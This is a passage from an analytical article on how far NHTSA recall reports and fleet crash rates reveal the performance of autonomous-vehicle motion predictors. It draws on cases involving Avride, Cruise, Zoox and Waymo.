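The San Francisco crash fits the definition of an irregular arrangement well, because the motorcycle shared a lane and moved sideways within it. The crash also helps illustrate why Su and colleagues' overlap rate matters in practice, since a planner that acts on a falsely predicted collision brakes unnecessarily, and whoever is behind may not be able to stop.

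### What recall reports leave out

The role of prediction in a crash is not always clear. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of the company Avride after 16 crashes, one of which led to an alleged minor injury. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes videos of Avride cars changing lanes into other vehicles and failing to slow for vehicles entering their lane. A predictor that misjudged those vehicles could produce this behaviour, but so could a planner that accepted too small a gap. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) does not mention prediction, and the remedy restricted lane changes.

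Even when a company names prediction in its account of a fix, it may have changed other parts of the system at the same time. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, on unexpected braking, credits updates to perception, prediction and planning together, so readers cannot tell how much the change to the predictor contributed.

The companies also have reasons to describe events in a particular way. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), which NHTSA suggested the company file, presents the filing as deference to the agency. Zoox preliminarily believed that neither of its braking problems was a defect, and filed in light of NHTSA's position.

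A more basic limit is that recalls start from failures. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that meet certain conditions, such as an airbag deployment or a collision with a vulnerable road user. If a car mispredicts a neighbour but brakes in time, the company has no crash to report. Nobody outside the companies knows how many towed pickups or articulated buses their cars have passed safely, so the recalls can't be used to estimate how much riskier these arrangements are than ordinary traffic. They do show that unusual links between road users have caused crashes, including links that are rare or absent in motorway recordings such as NGSIM.

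None of the reports describes how the predictor represented neighbours. Google and Waymo researchers have published and tested several attention-based predictors, but the recalls do not link those models to the cars that crashed. The cases therefore do not show whether grids or graphs work better. A graph edge could store the fixed distance between a tow truck and the pickup it is towing, and a fine grid could show the outlines of both. A model using either representation could still fail if its training data contained too few towed vehicles.

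### Crash rates of whole fleets

According to Waymo's own analysis, which *Fortune* reported in November 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. This is strong evidence about the whole system but a poor measure of the predictor, because a driverless car also never gets drunk or tired and looks in all directions at once. These advantages could produce a low crash rate even with a mediocre predictor, since a car that notices its mistake early can usually brake.

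The rate also includes failures unrelated to predicting other road users. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) covers two of these, and one followed a collision in which a Waymo car was obeying a police officer's directions.

Comparing software releases would come closer to isolating the predictor's effect, if little else changed between them. Waymo's August 2025 release is the nearest public example, since it changed the prediction method and the school-bus violations followed. Waymo linked the problem to 12 citations issued over about seven weeks. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove about two million miles a week in 2025, so it received roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. None of these events involved a collision, so they would not have affected the crash rate.
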